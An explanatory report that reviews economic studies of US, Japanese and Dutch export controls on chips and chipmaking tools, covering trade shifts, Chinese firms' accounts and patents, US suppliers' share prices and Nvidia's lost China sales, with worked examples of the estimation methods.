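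Hayakawa, Kimura and Yamanouchi, in *The Trade Effects of Export Control Regulations in Japan*, studied the export controls on chipmaking equipment that Japan introduced in July 2023. Japanese records have a single code for all the main chipmaking machines, and exports to China under it rose by about 75 per cent after the controls took effect. Chinese import records divide the same machines into ten codes. They show that purchases of Japanese machines for physical vapour deposition (a way of coating wafers with metal) fell by about two-thirds, while purchases of one type of lithography machine rose fivefold. The researchers suggest that these lithography machines were older models that the controls did not cover and that Chinese factories could use to make power chips for electric cars.

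Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that their broad categories hide such differences, but none of their robustness checks separates advanced products from ordinary ones.

American export data also miss most AI chips, which ship from Taiwan without passing through an American port. A lost sale to China appears in Taiwanese exports, if at all, so the 22 per cent fall in American chip exports mostly reflects other chips. The separate estimate for Taiwan, a fall of 26 per cent, is more relevant to AI chips, but it also includes phone chips and everything else that Taiwanese foundries make. Hayakawa found no significant change in Taiwan's main chip exports, but the data end before the 2023 rule stopped sales of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China.

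AI chips also often ship inside servers, which none of the 32 codes includes. The study therefore does not cover the gap between Chinese and Malaysian server records, which may reflect smuggling. Its chip results are better evidence about the chip trade in general than about China's access to AI computing power.

### Purchases ahead of other countries' rules

For tools that BIS first restricted in October 2022, the eighth month was June 2023. Japan had announced its own equipment rule in March and would begin enforcing it in July, and a Dutch rule was due in September. The jump the researchers found in month eight therefore came when Chinese buyers had the most reason to buy quickly. A slow search for new suppliers, or the time it takes to build and deliver a machine, would produce a similar delay.

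Bonnet and colleagues mention the expected Dutch and Japanese rules as one reason for the increase, but do not estimate how much those rules contributed. They find a larger increase after the November 2023 rule (74 per cent) than after the October 2022 rule (28 per cent), and attribute this partly to the later rule's wider scope. But they describe the later rule as including controls on high-bandwidth memory and about 140 Entity List additions, which BIS introduced only in December 2024, after their data end. Purchases ahead of further controls seem a better explanation for at least part of the difference.

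Hayakawa and colleagues found that equipment exports to China were about 21 per cent higher than expected between the announcement and the start of Japan's rule. Exports rose further after the rule took effect, which is some evidence that buyers were not only rushing to beat the deadline. However, orders placed before the deadline may have arrived late, and the researchers had only five months of data after it. ASML could keep shipping some restricted machines until the end of 2023, which extended the rush for Dutch tools.

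Caixin Global's *Japan's Chip Exports to China Surge as Bilateral Trade Rebounds* (2026) reports that Japanese equipment exports to China fell by only 2.3 per cent in 2025. This is weak evidence against a one-off stockpile, which should have led to a much steeper fall. The evidence is weak because Chinese firms may have kept stockpiling, especially after Washington tightened its equipment controls in December 2024.

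Most of the study's robustness checks address other concerns. When the researchers compare restricted products with all traded goods instead of only chip-related ones, the increase for equipment grows to 76 per cent and the fall in American chip exports grows to 26 per cent. Treating Russia and other embargoed countries as separate groups barely changes the results for China.

They also look for goods that might have reached China through Southeast Asia. American exports of restricted products to the ten ASEAN countries did not change significantly. Equipment exports from the other suppliers to ASEAN rose by 21 to 36 per cent, depending on the comparison. Some of these machines may have gone on to China, or they may have equipped new factories in the region.

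### Japanese parts after the Huawei rules

A control can also reduce sales of goods it does not cover. *Supply Chain Decoupling* (Ando, Hayakawa and Kimura 2024) examined Japanese exports to China after the United States restricted Huawei. The important change for Japan came in August 2020, when BIS tightened the foreign direct product rule and Huawei lost its supply of advanced chips from Taiwan and South Korea. Without those chips Huawei made fewer phones and less network equipment, so it needed fewer Japanese parts.

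The researchers found no clear sign of decoupling in trade data for whole industries. In data for detailed product codes, they found that exports in the category that includes phones, network equipment and their parts fell significantly. Kimura (2023), in *East Asian Economies Resist Decoupling*, reports an early estimate from the project that put the reduction in Japanese exports at 3.3 per cent compared with 2019. Bonnet and colleagues describe the result as a fall in exports of high-end chips, but Japan was not a major producer of those.

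The contrast with equipment makes economic sense. European and Japanese tools can partly replace American ones, so restricting American tools may raise demand for European and Japanese tools. But Huawei can use Japanese phone parts only with advanced chips, so restricting the chips lowers demand for the parts. Ando and colleagues found that Japanese exports of chipmaking inputs rose after BIS listed SMIC in December 2020. They had expected a fall, but buyers may have been replacing American supplies or stockpiling.

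Hayakawa and Ito, in *The ripple beyond borders*, used company records from 2016 to 2021 to compare 17 Japanese firms that were major suppliers to Huawei, along with their affiliates, with similar Japanese exporters. The suppliers' exports to China fell in 2020. Their sales to unrelated Chinese customers had recovered by 2021, except among firms that spent heavily on research, whose specialised parts were probably harder to sell to anyone else. The suppliers also shipped more to their own affiliates outside China, and their total sales held steady or grew.

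### Chinese investment abroad

Chinese firms can also respond to controls by producing in another country. *How Export Controls Reshape China's Outward FDI* (Liu and Lu, 2026) measures this with a database of investment projects, sorted by industry and destination. It uses Callaway and Sant'Anna's method to compare industries in which China faced a foreign export control with industries in which it never did, over five years before and after the first control.

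| Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Value of investment where Chinese firms invested both before and after the control | +120% |
| Chance of any Chinese investment, all destinations | No significant change |
| Chance of any Chinese investment, five "connector" economies | From 4.9% to about 8% |
| Chance of any Chinese investment, ASEAN countries | From 4.1% to about 7.3% |

The connector economies are Vietnam, Poland, Mexico, Morocco and Indonesia, which trade heavily with both the Chinese and Western blocs. In relative terms, the chance of Chinese investment rose by 62 per cent in these economies and by 78 per cent in ASEAN.

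The 120 per cent figure comes from only 229 of the 2,654 combinations of industry and destination affected by controls, and its margin of error runs from about 30 to 270 per cent. When Liu and Lu include combinations without investment, the average effect is small and only weakly significant. The controls therefore appear to have increased investment where Chinese firms were already present, but to have brought them into new industries in only a few countries.

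Tariffs are a rival explanation, since a Chinese firm might build in Vietnam to avoid American duties on goods from China. If so, Vietnam's exports to the United States should rise in the industries concerned. Liu and Lu find no such increase in the host countries. They do find that these industries' imports of key production inputs from China rose by roughly 76 per cent across all host countries and about 135 per cent in ASEAN. This suggests that Chinese firms moved part of their production but kept their suppliers in China. However, the trade estimates rely on only 26 comparison units, and new factories can take years to start exporting.

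The study covers export controls by every country and in many industries, including household appliances and plastics, so its results may not hold for chips. Its investment figures also use the dates when companies announced projects, and some announced factories are never built.

### When a trade shift becomes structural

A new supplier changes access as soon as it delivers. If a Chinese chipmaker gets a Dutch machine after losing an American one, the control has reduced its access by less than the lost American sale suggests. Whether the industry has changed depends on what happens once the rush is over. The invented figures below are China's yearly equipment imports by origin:

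| Period | United States | European Union | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| During the rush | 30 | 70 | 60 | 160 |
| Later, if the shift was temporary | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| Later, if the shift lasted | 15 | 50 | 35 | 100 |

During the rush, the European share rises from 30 to 44 per cent, but we cannot tell from these figures alone which of the last two rows will follow. The shift becomes structural if European firms keep a larger share after total imports return to normal. It is more likely to last once a chipmaker has adjusted its production process to the new machines and trained its engineers to use them, because switching back would mean repeating that work. The increase Bonnet and colleagues found is therefore good evidence of an access effect, but their data end too early to establish a structural effect. Chinese investment abroad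 becomes structural once the factories are operating, even if trade through them is still small.

A lasting shift can also reduce trade if the new suppliers are domestic. In 2019, Japan tightened controls on chip materials bound for South Korea. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The impact of export controls on international trade*, found that South Korea bought more from Belgium, the United States and Taiwan, and that Korean firms and Japanese-owned plants in South Korea produced more locally. Output that replaces imports never crosses a border, so customs data show only the fall in imports. If China's equipment imports fall in the next few years, trade figures alone will not show whether its chipmakers are short of tools or are buying them from Chinese companies.

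## Company accounts and share prices in China and the United States

Company accounts can show whether a firm's sales and workforce fell after a control, and share prices show how much damage investors expected when BIS announced it. Studies of both find that firms on the Entity List shrank and that their American suppliers lost business. But most of the listings studied predate October 2022, so these studies are a poor guide to the effects of the broader chip rules that followed.

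### Listed Chinese firms

Albertson and colleagues compared the accounts of 149 Chinese firms on the Entity List with those of similar unlisted firms, using yearly data from 2012 to 2024 and the ATT(g,t) estimator. They report that over the five years after listing, several measures were on average lower than they would otherwise have been: revenue by 58 per cent, employment by 33 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent, cash by 51 per cent, and intangible assets such as patents and licences by 61 per cent. They found no significant change in profit, in physical assets such as buildings and machinery, or in the solvency ratio, which is the share of a firm's assets funded by its owners rather than its lenders.

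These figures are probably log points rather than true percentages. The researchers used the logarithm of each outcome and tell readers to treat the averages like ordinary regression coefficients. They call the figures percentages but do not mention converting them. A coefficient of −0.58, or a fall of 58 log points, converts to a fall of only 44 per cent.

| Outcome | Published fall | True fall if the figure is in log points |
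|---|---|---|
| Revenue, five-year average | 58% | 44% |
| Employment, five-year average | 33% | 28% |
| Total assets, five-year average | 36% | 30% |
| Revenue, year one | 35% | 30% |
| Revenue, year five | 82% | 56% |
| Employment, year one | 17% | 16% |
| Employment, year five | 64% | 47% |

The difference matters most in the fifth year, when a firm that would otherwise have earned 100 million yuan would earn 18 million on one reading and 44 million on the other.

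A listing cuts off a firm's American inputs but not its customers, so it is not obvious why revenue should fall. Albertson and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the firm's products may be worse without American components, customers may see the listing as a warning, or the firm may be unable to make enough to fill its orders. The accounts cannot separate these explanations, which have different long-run implications. Better Chinese components would solve the first and third problems but would not necessarily bring back customers who fear getting into trouble with Washington.

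Revenue fell faster than employment, so listed firms had more staff for each yuan of sales. They drew on their cash first and held on to workers and machinery, which the researchers compare to how firms respond to a temporary shock. Intangible assets recovered somewhat in the fourth and fifth years. A firm that has kept its engineers and equipment can expand again once it finds new suppliers, so the fall in revenue does not by itself show that China's industry has permanently lost capacity.

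To compare industries, the researchers used a second method that works with small groups. They paired each listed firm with an unlisted firm drawn at random from the same industry, with more similar firms more likely to be drawn, then repeated the draw many times and averaged the results. Revenue fell in every group of industries over the three years studied, but it fell sooner in electronics and computers. Computer firms cut staff roughly in line with sales. Electronics firms faced higher costs and had more staff for each yuan of revenue.

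The assets and debts of electronics and computer firms did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that the state may have protected some of these firms or given them easier access to loans. But splitting 149 firms by industry leaves small groups, in which even a large change may not be statistically significant.

### Which firms the averages cover

The sample includes only firms with three years of accounts after BIS listed them, so it leaves out every firm listed in 2023 or 2024. Those firms make up 491 of the 1,227 Chinese firms on the list, or 40 per cent. The one-year estimate excludes them too, and the five-year estimate covers only firms listed before 2020. The sample also omits firms that closed soon after they were listed, which makes the average loss look smaller. Counting business that moved to sister companies as lost makes it look larger.

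The firms in the sample averaged 637 employees before listing, with a standard deviation of 373. Huawei has nearly 200,000 employees, and including it would push the standard deviation into the thousands, so it cannot be in these averages unless the researchers capped extreme values. The listed firms also come from 57 industries, many of which have little to do with chips. The study is good evidence about medium-sized firms that BIS named, but it provides little evidence about the few large companies on which China's AI chip industry depends.

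The study also does not measure the effects of chip rules that apply to companies BIS has not listed. It treats an unlisted Chinese cloud company as unaffected, even though the October 2022 rule stopped that company from buying H100s for use in China.

### How to calculate an abnormal return

To measure how share prices react to a listing, researchers estimate the return that investors would normally have earned on the shares that day, given how the market moved, and subtract it from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return:

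$$AR_t = R_t - (\alpha + \beta R_{m,t})$$

R<sub>t</sub> is the return on the company's shares on day t, and R<sub>m,t</sub> is the return on the whole market. α is the shares' usual daily gain or loss when the market does not move, and β is how strongly they respond to market movements. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period that the announcement should not have affected.

Suppose a chip company is worth $20 billion when BIS lists one of its Chinese customers. In the period before the listing, α was zero and the shares moved 1.5 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market.

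| Trading day | Market return | Expected return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | −1.0% | −1.5% | −3.5% | −2.0% |
| Next day | +0.4% | +0.6% | −0.2% | −0.8% |
| Second day after | −0.2% | −0.3% | 0.0% | +0.3% |
| Sum | −0.8% | −1.2% | −3.7% | −2.5% |

The cumulative abnormal return is −2.5 per cent, or a loss of about $500 million in the company's market value. The result depends on the estimate of β. If the shares actually moved 2 per cent for every 1 per cent move in the market, the expected return would be −1.6 per cent and the abnormal loss would be 2.1 per cent, or $420 million. Studies often also adjust for differences in returns between small and large companies and between cheap and expensive shares.

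The $500 million is a forecast by investors, because a share price depends on the profits they expect over many years. Ignoring interest, they might expect the company to earn $50 million less a year for ten years, or see a one-in-five chance that it will earn $2.5 billion less in total. Their forecast can be wrong, for instance if BIS grants more licences than they expected.

The price change also leaves out any effect that investors already expected. If they had thought a listing 60 per cent likely and expected it to cost $500 million, the shares would already have lost $300 million in value, and would lose only the remaining $200 million when BIS announced the listing.

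### American suppliers

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on the Entity List or on either of two smaller lists, one of military users and one of buyers it could not verify. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the study, a later version of *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*. The February 2025 revision covers 250 cases between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 suppliers. On average, a supplier's shares lost 2.5 per cent more than expected between the announcement and 20 trading days later.

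Results varied widely between companies, and in a quarter of cases the shares did at least 2.4 per cent better than expected. The cases were not independent, since one listing could affect many suppliers on the same day. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a draft marked "very preliminary", reports a sharp rise in the number of affected American suppliers when BIS listed Huawei in May 2019. The United States had raised tariffs on Chinese goods less than a week earlier. Adjusting for the whole market does not remove the effect of news that hits chip shares harder than others.

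Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value. They multiply this by 156 suppliers to get a total loss of about $130 billion from listings over more than a decade. They appear to have calculated the average loss by applying the 2.5 per cent average fall to the average supplier's value of about $34 billion. This works only if large and small companies fell by similar percentages. If a company worth $100 billion falls by 1 per cent and another worth $1 billion falls by 4 per cent, the average fall is 2.5 per cent. Applying that percentage to their average value implies a combined loss of about $2.5 billion, but the actual loss is $1.04 billion.

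The study also used company accounts to measure later results. It analyzed each wave of listings separately, following affected suppliers from three years before the listings to three years after. It compared them with similar-sized exporters to China in the same broad industry that did not yet have a customer on a BIS list. The sample ran to 2022 and had 655 firms, including 126 affected suppliers.

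| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change relative to similar firms |
|---|---|
| Revenue | −8.6% |
| Employment | −6.6% |
| Operating profit relative to assets | Fall equal to 25% of its average level |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | No significant change |

The revenue and employment figures also come from logarithms, but converting them to percentages makes little difference for changes this small. Because investment did not change, the authors conclude that the suppliers' long-term prospects were much the same and that the suppliers adjusted by cutting staff.

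The way this part of the study selects cases could exaggerate the damage. BIS sometimes lists several subsidiaries of the same Chinese company at different times. The researchers included a supplier only if its shares had fallen most after the first of those listings, which removed 17 of the 156 cases. They wanted to find the listing that mattered most to the supplier, but selecting cases by share price may favour firms that did badly. They report similar but less precise results when they put the 17 cases back.

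The fall in profit is hard to reconcile with the fall in share prices. If investors had expected operating profit to stay a quarter lower permanently, the shares should have lost far more than 2.5 per cent. Investors may have expected a quick recovery or underestimated the damage. The suppliers' profits may also have fallen for other reasons. About a third of the American suppliers that Liu and colleagues identified were chip companies, and world chip sales slumped in 2019, the year of the Huawei listing. The broad industry group that contains chipmakers also contains makers of lamps and household appliances, which would not have suffered from that slump.

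Bank records add some evidence of financial strain. Crosignani and colleagues used confidential loan data for 331 exporters to China, including 71 affected suppliers. Banks' commitments of term loans, which a firm borrows for a fixed period, fell by about 47 per cent for the affected suppliers, though the estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 13 to 67 per cent. Credit lines did not change significantly, and total credit fell by about 13 per cent, a result that was only weakly significant. Banks also charged these firms more and lent for shorter periods, which suggests that the banks saw more risk and the suppliers had not simply chosen to borrow less.

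### Lost customers and new suppliers

If American suppliers could easily find other buyers, an export-control listing would cost them little. To test this, Crosignani and colleagues used a commercial database of supplier and customer relationships. The percentages below are converted from their coefficients.

| Relationship | Change after a listing |
|---|---|
| American suppliers ending sales to unlisted Chinese customers | +50% to +75% |
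| American suppliers finding new Chinese customers | −38% to −41% |
| American suppliers' total number of customers | −13% |
| American suppliers' number of American customers | No significant change |
| Listed Chinese firms dropping American suppliers | +70% to +76% |
| Listed Chinese firms finding new Chinese suppliers | +49% to +60% |
| Listed Chinese firms' total number of suppliers | No significant change |

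The study's text puts the fall in new Chinese customers at 60 to 68 per cent, which is too high because the negative coefficients were converted as though they were positive.

Within three years, the American suppliers had not found replacement customers at home or in friendly countries. The margin of error for the change in their number of American customers runs from a 23 per cent fall to a 7 per cent rise, so any replacement at home was probably small. The shares of customers in the European Union and in allied Asian countries did not change significantly either.

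But the database counts customers, not the value of their orders. A supplier that loses a Chinese phone maker and doubles its sales to an existing American customer may replace the revenue without gaining a customer. The database also relies on company filings, websites and press reports, and a supplier has good reason to mention fewer Chinese customers once BIS lists one of them.

The size of the fall is also a little puzzling. Chinese companies made up only 9.4 per cent of the average affected supplier's customers, so even losing all of them would not normally reduce the total by 13 per cent. The suppliers may also have lost customers elsewhere, or a few large suppliers may have had an unusual number of Chinese customers. Otherwise, part of the fall must have another cause.

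A similar pattern followed the controls that the United States placed on exports to Russia in 2014. *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a US Census Bureau paper by Basker and Kamal (2026), found that the affected American firms exported less of the restricted goods to Russia, but also less of other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. Because the study uses export records, it does not depend on which customers a company chooses to disclose. Its findings make broader losses among the suppliers of Chinese firms more plausible, although American firms sold much less technology to Russia than to China.

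The listed Chinese firms found replacements faster. The Chinese share of their suppliers rose by about a third, for example from 40 to 54 per cent, while their total number of suppliers stayed about the same. This is direct evidence of localisation, but it comes from only 211 yearly observations of listed firms.

A firm can replace every American supplier and still lose sales if the new parts are slower, less reliable or more expensive, which may explain why Albertson and colleagues found a large fall in revenue despite these new suppliers. The two studies also cover different firms, since only companies with publicly known suppliers appear in the database. If replacement parts are the main problem, listed firms' revenue should recover as Chinese suppliers improve. The five-year estimates show no such recovery, but they come from firms that BIS listed when there were fewer Chinese alternatives.

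Suppliers to the listed firms also gained in allied countries, where their revenue was 14 to 17 per cent higher than that of similar companies. Across all suppliers outside the United States, the gain was only 3 to 5 per cent and at most weakly significant. The researchers suggest that allied firms gained more because their products are closer substitutes for American ones.

Supporters of controls see these gains as the main problem. In CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a contributor replying to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the supplier study, accepts that controls cost American companies sales and profits but argues that the companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. In the contributor's view, the worst outcome is for allied firms to take the lost orders and help China catch up, so allies should adopt the same controls. Crosignani and colleagues instead suggest policies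 that would increase domestic demand for the restricted products. Allied controls would stop foreign rivals from taking the orders, but they would not replace the American suppliers' lost revenue.

Investors also seem to have expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. Liu and colleagues measured abnormal returns from five trading days before the first news of a listing to five days after. Shares in the listed firms' Chinese suppliers gained 3.48 per cent, while shares in their American suppliers lost 2.70 per cent. The American result is close to that of Crosignani and colleagues, but the two are not fully independent because both studies use the same supplier database and many of the same listings.

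The Chinese suppliers' share-price gain also reflects investors' expectations. Investors may have expected orders that used to go to American companies, or they may have expected Beijing to subsidise the whole industry. The sample includes companies that had supplied the listed firm in the previous five years, so some may no longer have been suppliers. Later accounts only modestly support the investors' forecast. The Chinese suppliers' yearly profit rose by about 0.4 per cent of their assets, compared with an average of nearly 6 per cent among all listed Chinese companies, and the researchers describe the increase as marginal.

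### Nvidia's lost sales in China

The same export control can appear in a company's accounts as both a charge and lost sales. After BIS required a licence for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips it had made, and supplies it had agreed to buy, that it no longer expected to use. It also reported being unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

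Adding the charge to the lost sales would count some of the damage twice. Suppose a chip costs $4,000 to make and would have sold for $10,000. If Nvidia cannot sell it, an expected profit of $6,000 becomes a loss of $4,000. The difference is $10,000, the full value of the lost sale, which already includes the $4,000 charge.

A charge is also an estimate that can change. Later in 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of the charge.

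These losses are small next to Nvidia's growth. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. The $8 billion it expected to lose in one quarter of 2025 is about a seventh of that increase.

In its latest forecast, Nvidia assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China and expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. Without the extra week in that quarter, the forecast would be about $121 billion, and growth from the previous quarter would be about 4 per cent instead of 12.

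Assuming that Nvidia makes no sales in China does not isolate the cost of the American controls, because the Chinese government had also limited purchases. The US government was still licensing the H200 when Nvidia stopped selling it in China. To measure that cost, an analyst would have to estimate what Chinese companies would have bought if neither government had intervened. Their orders for the H20 are an imperfect guide, because that chip existed only as a substitute for better ones they could not legally buy.

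The cost to Nvidia also depends on whether it had chips to spare. If other customers were waiting for every chip TSMC could make, Nvidia could sell them the chips China did not buy and lose only the difference in price, if any. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, which suggests that it expected to need much more than it had already secured. This applies less to the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China and had already made or ordered in large numbers.

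Most American suppliers to listed Chinese firms had no comparable boom to make up for lost customers, so Nvidia's record sales are consistent with the average losses that Crosignani and colleagues found. Despite those record sales, Nvidia could still lose sales later if Chinese developers adapt their software to Huawei's chips and keep using them after Nvidia is free to return. None of Nvidia's 2025 charges included such losses.

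## Research spending and patents

A Chinese firm that loses access to American technology may cut research because it earns less, or do more research to develop replacements. If controls strengthen Chinese competitors, their research spending and patent applications should rise years before their market share does. The most detailed evidence of such a rise concerns a rule that the United States issued in 2007. Studies of more recent Entity List additions have conflicting results.

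### The 2007 China rule

In June 2007, BIS began requiring licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. Many exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had military ties, so they avoided any sale that might break the rule. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies how Chinese manufacturers responded up to 2013.

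In July 2006, BIS published a draft that covered 77 product categories. After public comments and a review, it dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. The researchers compare firms that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported some of the 18 but none of the 59. Their sample has about 10,400 firms. The regression includes a baseline for each firm and for each county in each year, and allows firms with different records of growth, research and patenting to follow different paths.

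| Outcome | Share of firms before 2007 | Change in that share | Change in amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | 27% | −18.2 points | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from anywhere | 53% | −10.1 points | −55.4% |
| Research spending | 32% | +3.6 points | +49.1% |
| Patent applications | 12% | +2.8 points | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled goods | 2% | +1.1 points | +65.1% |
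| Patent applications on other subjects | 12% | +2.9 points | +41.6% |
| Active inventors (people named on that year's applications) | 14% | +2.3 points | +30.4% |

Firms did not replace the lost American goods by buying more from other countries. Their sales fell by 3.4 per cent and their capital by 5.7 per cent relative to the comparison group, though the fall in sales is only weakly significant.

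The share of firms doing research rose sharply in the first two years after the 2007 rule and stayed higher. Patenting also rose and was still higher in 2013. These increases look more like a lasting change than a brief reaction, but the study does not cover whether the inventions went into production.

Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods rose by 361 per cent, the largest percentage increase in the study. The base was only 0.02 applications per firm per year, and the increase was 0.07, or one extra application per firm every 14 years. The 1,321 affected suppliers together filed about 90 more applications a year. The suppliers' total patenting and research spending did not change significantly.

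### Problems with the 2007 comparison

BIS chose which products to drop from the list mainly by their military usefulness, then by how much American firms exported and whether other countries sold them. The goods that stayed on the list were therefore more useful to China's military, and Beijing had its own reasons to pay for research on them. Patenting rose mainly among private firms, which makes state direction a less likely explanation. But private firms can also receive subsidies, and the sample contains very few state-owned firms to compare them with.

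The rule also coincided with a boom in Chinese patenting. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, date the boom to 2007–2011 and note that makers of telecommunications equipment and computers were especially likely to file patents for strategic reasons. The controlled list included telephone switches, transmitters and computers, while the dropped list included machines for textiles, rubber and plastics. The boom alone could therefore have raised patenting more among the affected firms. Local governments were also subsidising patents. According to *Trading Quality for Quantity?* (2025), the subsidies had a lasting effect only on the number of applications.

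The same boom could explain much of the suppliers' result. Affected suppliers worked in the industries that made controlled goods, while comparison suppliers worked in other industries. If every firm had filed more patents in its own field, only the affected suppliers would have filed more patents related to controlled goods.

The researchers also had no supplier records from before 2014, so they identified the importers' suppliers from that year's tax invoices. A firm that developed a replacement after 2007 and won customers with it would appear in those invoices, but one that tried and failed might not. This probably makes the suppliers' response look stronger than it was.

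Part of the fall in imports comes from how the researchers defined the groups. A firm that bought an American lathe in 2004 and never needed another would belong to the affected group, and its imports of controlled goods would fall to zero with or without a rule. A comparison firm had by definition bought no controlled goods before 2007, so its imports of them could only rise. Both patterns would begin in 2007. When the researchers compared controlled products with dropped products, imports of the controlled ones still fell, but only three of the six estimates were statistically significant, and those only weakly. With just 77 products, this test could easily miss a real effect.

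The percentage changes in amounts also depend on the unit of measurement. Most firms reported no research spending, so instead of a logarithm the researchers used a similar function that is defined at zero, the inverse hyperbolic sine:

$$\operatorname{asinh}(y) = \ln\left(y + \sqrt{y^2 + 1}\right)$$

When a firm starts to spend on research, this value jumps from zero to a number that depends on whether y is in yuan or thousands of yuan. If the researchers had used a unit a thousand times smaller, the value for every firm with research spending would have been higher by ln(1000), or about 6.9. Since the rule raised the share of such firms by 3.6 points, the estimated coefficient would have risen from 0.395 to:

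$$0.395 + 0.036 \times 6.9 \approx 0.64$$

The reported increase in research spending would then have been about 90 per cent instead of 49 per cent, from the same data. The changes in the share of firms do not have this problem, and they imply that about a ninth more firms did research and nearly a quarter more applied for patents.

In one check, Liu and colleagues pair each affected firm with a comparison firm that had similar sales, staff, research and patents before 2007. The increase in patenting remains strongly significant, but the increase in research spending does not. In another, they weight comparison firms to match the affected group's earlier path. Most estimates are then similar in size but less certain, partly because this method excludes about two-thirds of the observations.

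Another check counts only invention patents that the Chinese patent office later granted. Since 2008, examiners have had to reject applications for technology already known abroad, so copied foreign designs should not pass. The number of granted patents also rose. The results also hold after adjustments for state ownership, market concentration, tariffs and trade with the United States. Together, these checks make it fairly convincing that patenting increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and the evidence that research spending increased is weaker.

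### From machine tools to advanced chips

The 2007 list covered goods such as lathes, ball bearings, optical fibre and jet engines. The customs categories are so broad that they also include laptops, headphones and lamps. The study gives semiconductors as an example of a controlled product, but its list of categories does not include them. The closest category is instruments for testing chips and wafers. BIS dropped a similar category, optical instruments for inspecting wafers.

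Chinese firms have a stronger reason to develop replacements now than in 2007, but the task is much harder. The 2007 rule applied only to military uses, whereas the 2022 rules stopped sales to civilian buyers and covered many foreign-made goods. In 2007, Chinese engineers trying to replace an American lathe could study machines from several countries. Chinese firms cannot study ASML's EUV lithography machines in the same way because China cannot buy them.

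In *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, Blanding and Wen (2026) use the 2007 results to warn that today's controls may backfire. The results are a good reason to expect more research in China after 2022, but they cannot show whether that research will produce a working lithography machine or how long that would take.

### Firms on the Entity List

*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank study, finds that Chinese firms added to the Entity List between 2013 and 2019 applied for 9.9 per cent fewer patents than similar unlisted firms. Weighting patents by citations increases the difference to 14.0 per cent. The reduction came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

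The 2007 rule took away goods, which gave firms a reason to invent replacements. A listing also drives away research partners, and a firm that depended on them may invent less. This may explain why the result for listings is the opposite of the one for the 2007 rule.

*Trading Quality for Quantity?* follows 2,891 publicly traded Chinese manufacturers from 2015 to 2023. It finds that patent applications increased after an export control listing, but patent quality fell, as measured by how often the patent office granted patents through its fast track. The decline in quality was mainly in state-owned firms and in fields that Chinese industrial policy did not favour. The study counts publicly traded affiliates of a listed group as controlled, including 14 companies in the aircraft maker AVIC's group, so some of its "controlled" firms were not on the list themselves.

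Hayakawa and Yang study research spending at similar companies from 2015 to 2022 and find no significant change after a listing. They find that total assets fell by about 6 per cent, although the fall was not significant with another estimation method. The fall in assets helps explain why some earlier studies, which divided research spending by assets, reported an increase in research. If a firm has assets of 100 and spends 5 on research, its ratio is 5 per cent. If its assets fall to 94 and its spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 5.3 per cent although the firm is doing no more research.

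Huawei is the best-known example of a firm that spent more on research after its listing. According to Hayakawa and Yang, its research budget rose from 101.5 billion yuan in 2018, the last full year before the listing, to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12 per cent a year. But the budget had grown by about 19 per cent a year between 2015 and 2018, so the increase after 2018 is not evidence that the controls made Huawei do more research.

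### More patents and lower profits

Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, study the separation of the two countries' technology more broadly. They measure it with patent citations, the references to earlier inventions that a patent must include. Let p<sub>cu</sub> be how readily Chinese patents cite American ones relative to Chinese ones, and p<sub>uc</sub> the reverse for American patents. Their two measures simplify to:

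$$\text{decoupling} = 1 - \frac{p_{cu} + p_{uc}}{2} \qquad\qquad \text{Chinese dependence} = p_{cu} - p_{uc}$$

If p<sub>cu</sub> is 0.6 and p<sub>uc</sub> is 0.2, for example, decoupling is 0.6 and China's dependence is 0.4. Decoupling is zero if inventors cite foreign patents as readily as domestic ones, and one if they cite only domestic patents. By this measure, the two countries' technology became steadily more integrated after 2000. China's dependence on the United States rose until about 2009 and then declined, well before the recent chip controls.

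The researchers then compare decoupling in each field with the later performance of publicly traded firms. A 2022 presentation of the work by Han and colleagues gives results from 14,739 yearly observations of Chinese firms and 13,884 of American firms. It estimates what would follow if decoupling rose by as much as it had changed between 2000 and 2019:

| Outcome for Chinese firms | Estimated change | When |
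|---|---|---|
| Patents | +12.4% | One year later |
| Return on invested capital | −0.6 percentage points, or 7.6% of the average | One year later |
| Market value relative to assets | −3.0% | One year later |
| Productivity | −2.3% | Two to three years later |

The estimates for return on capital and productivity are only weakly significant. Citations per patent did not change significantly, and neither did any of the outcomes for American firms.

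Han and colleagues attribute the Chinese pattern to "reinventing the wheel," in which firms that cannot build on foreign technology have to spend money developing their own version. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of export controls. A field can also become more separate when Chinese firms start filing many minor patents that cite each other, which would increase the patent count too.

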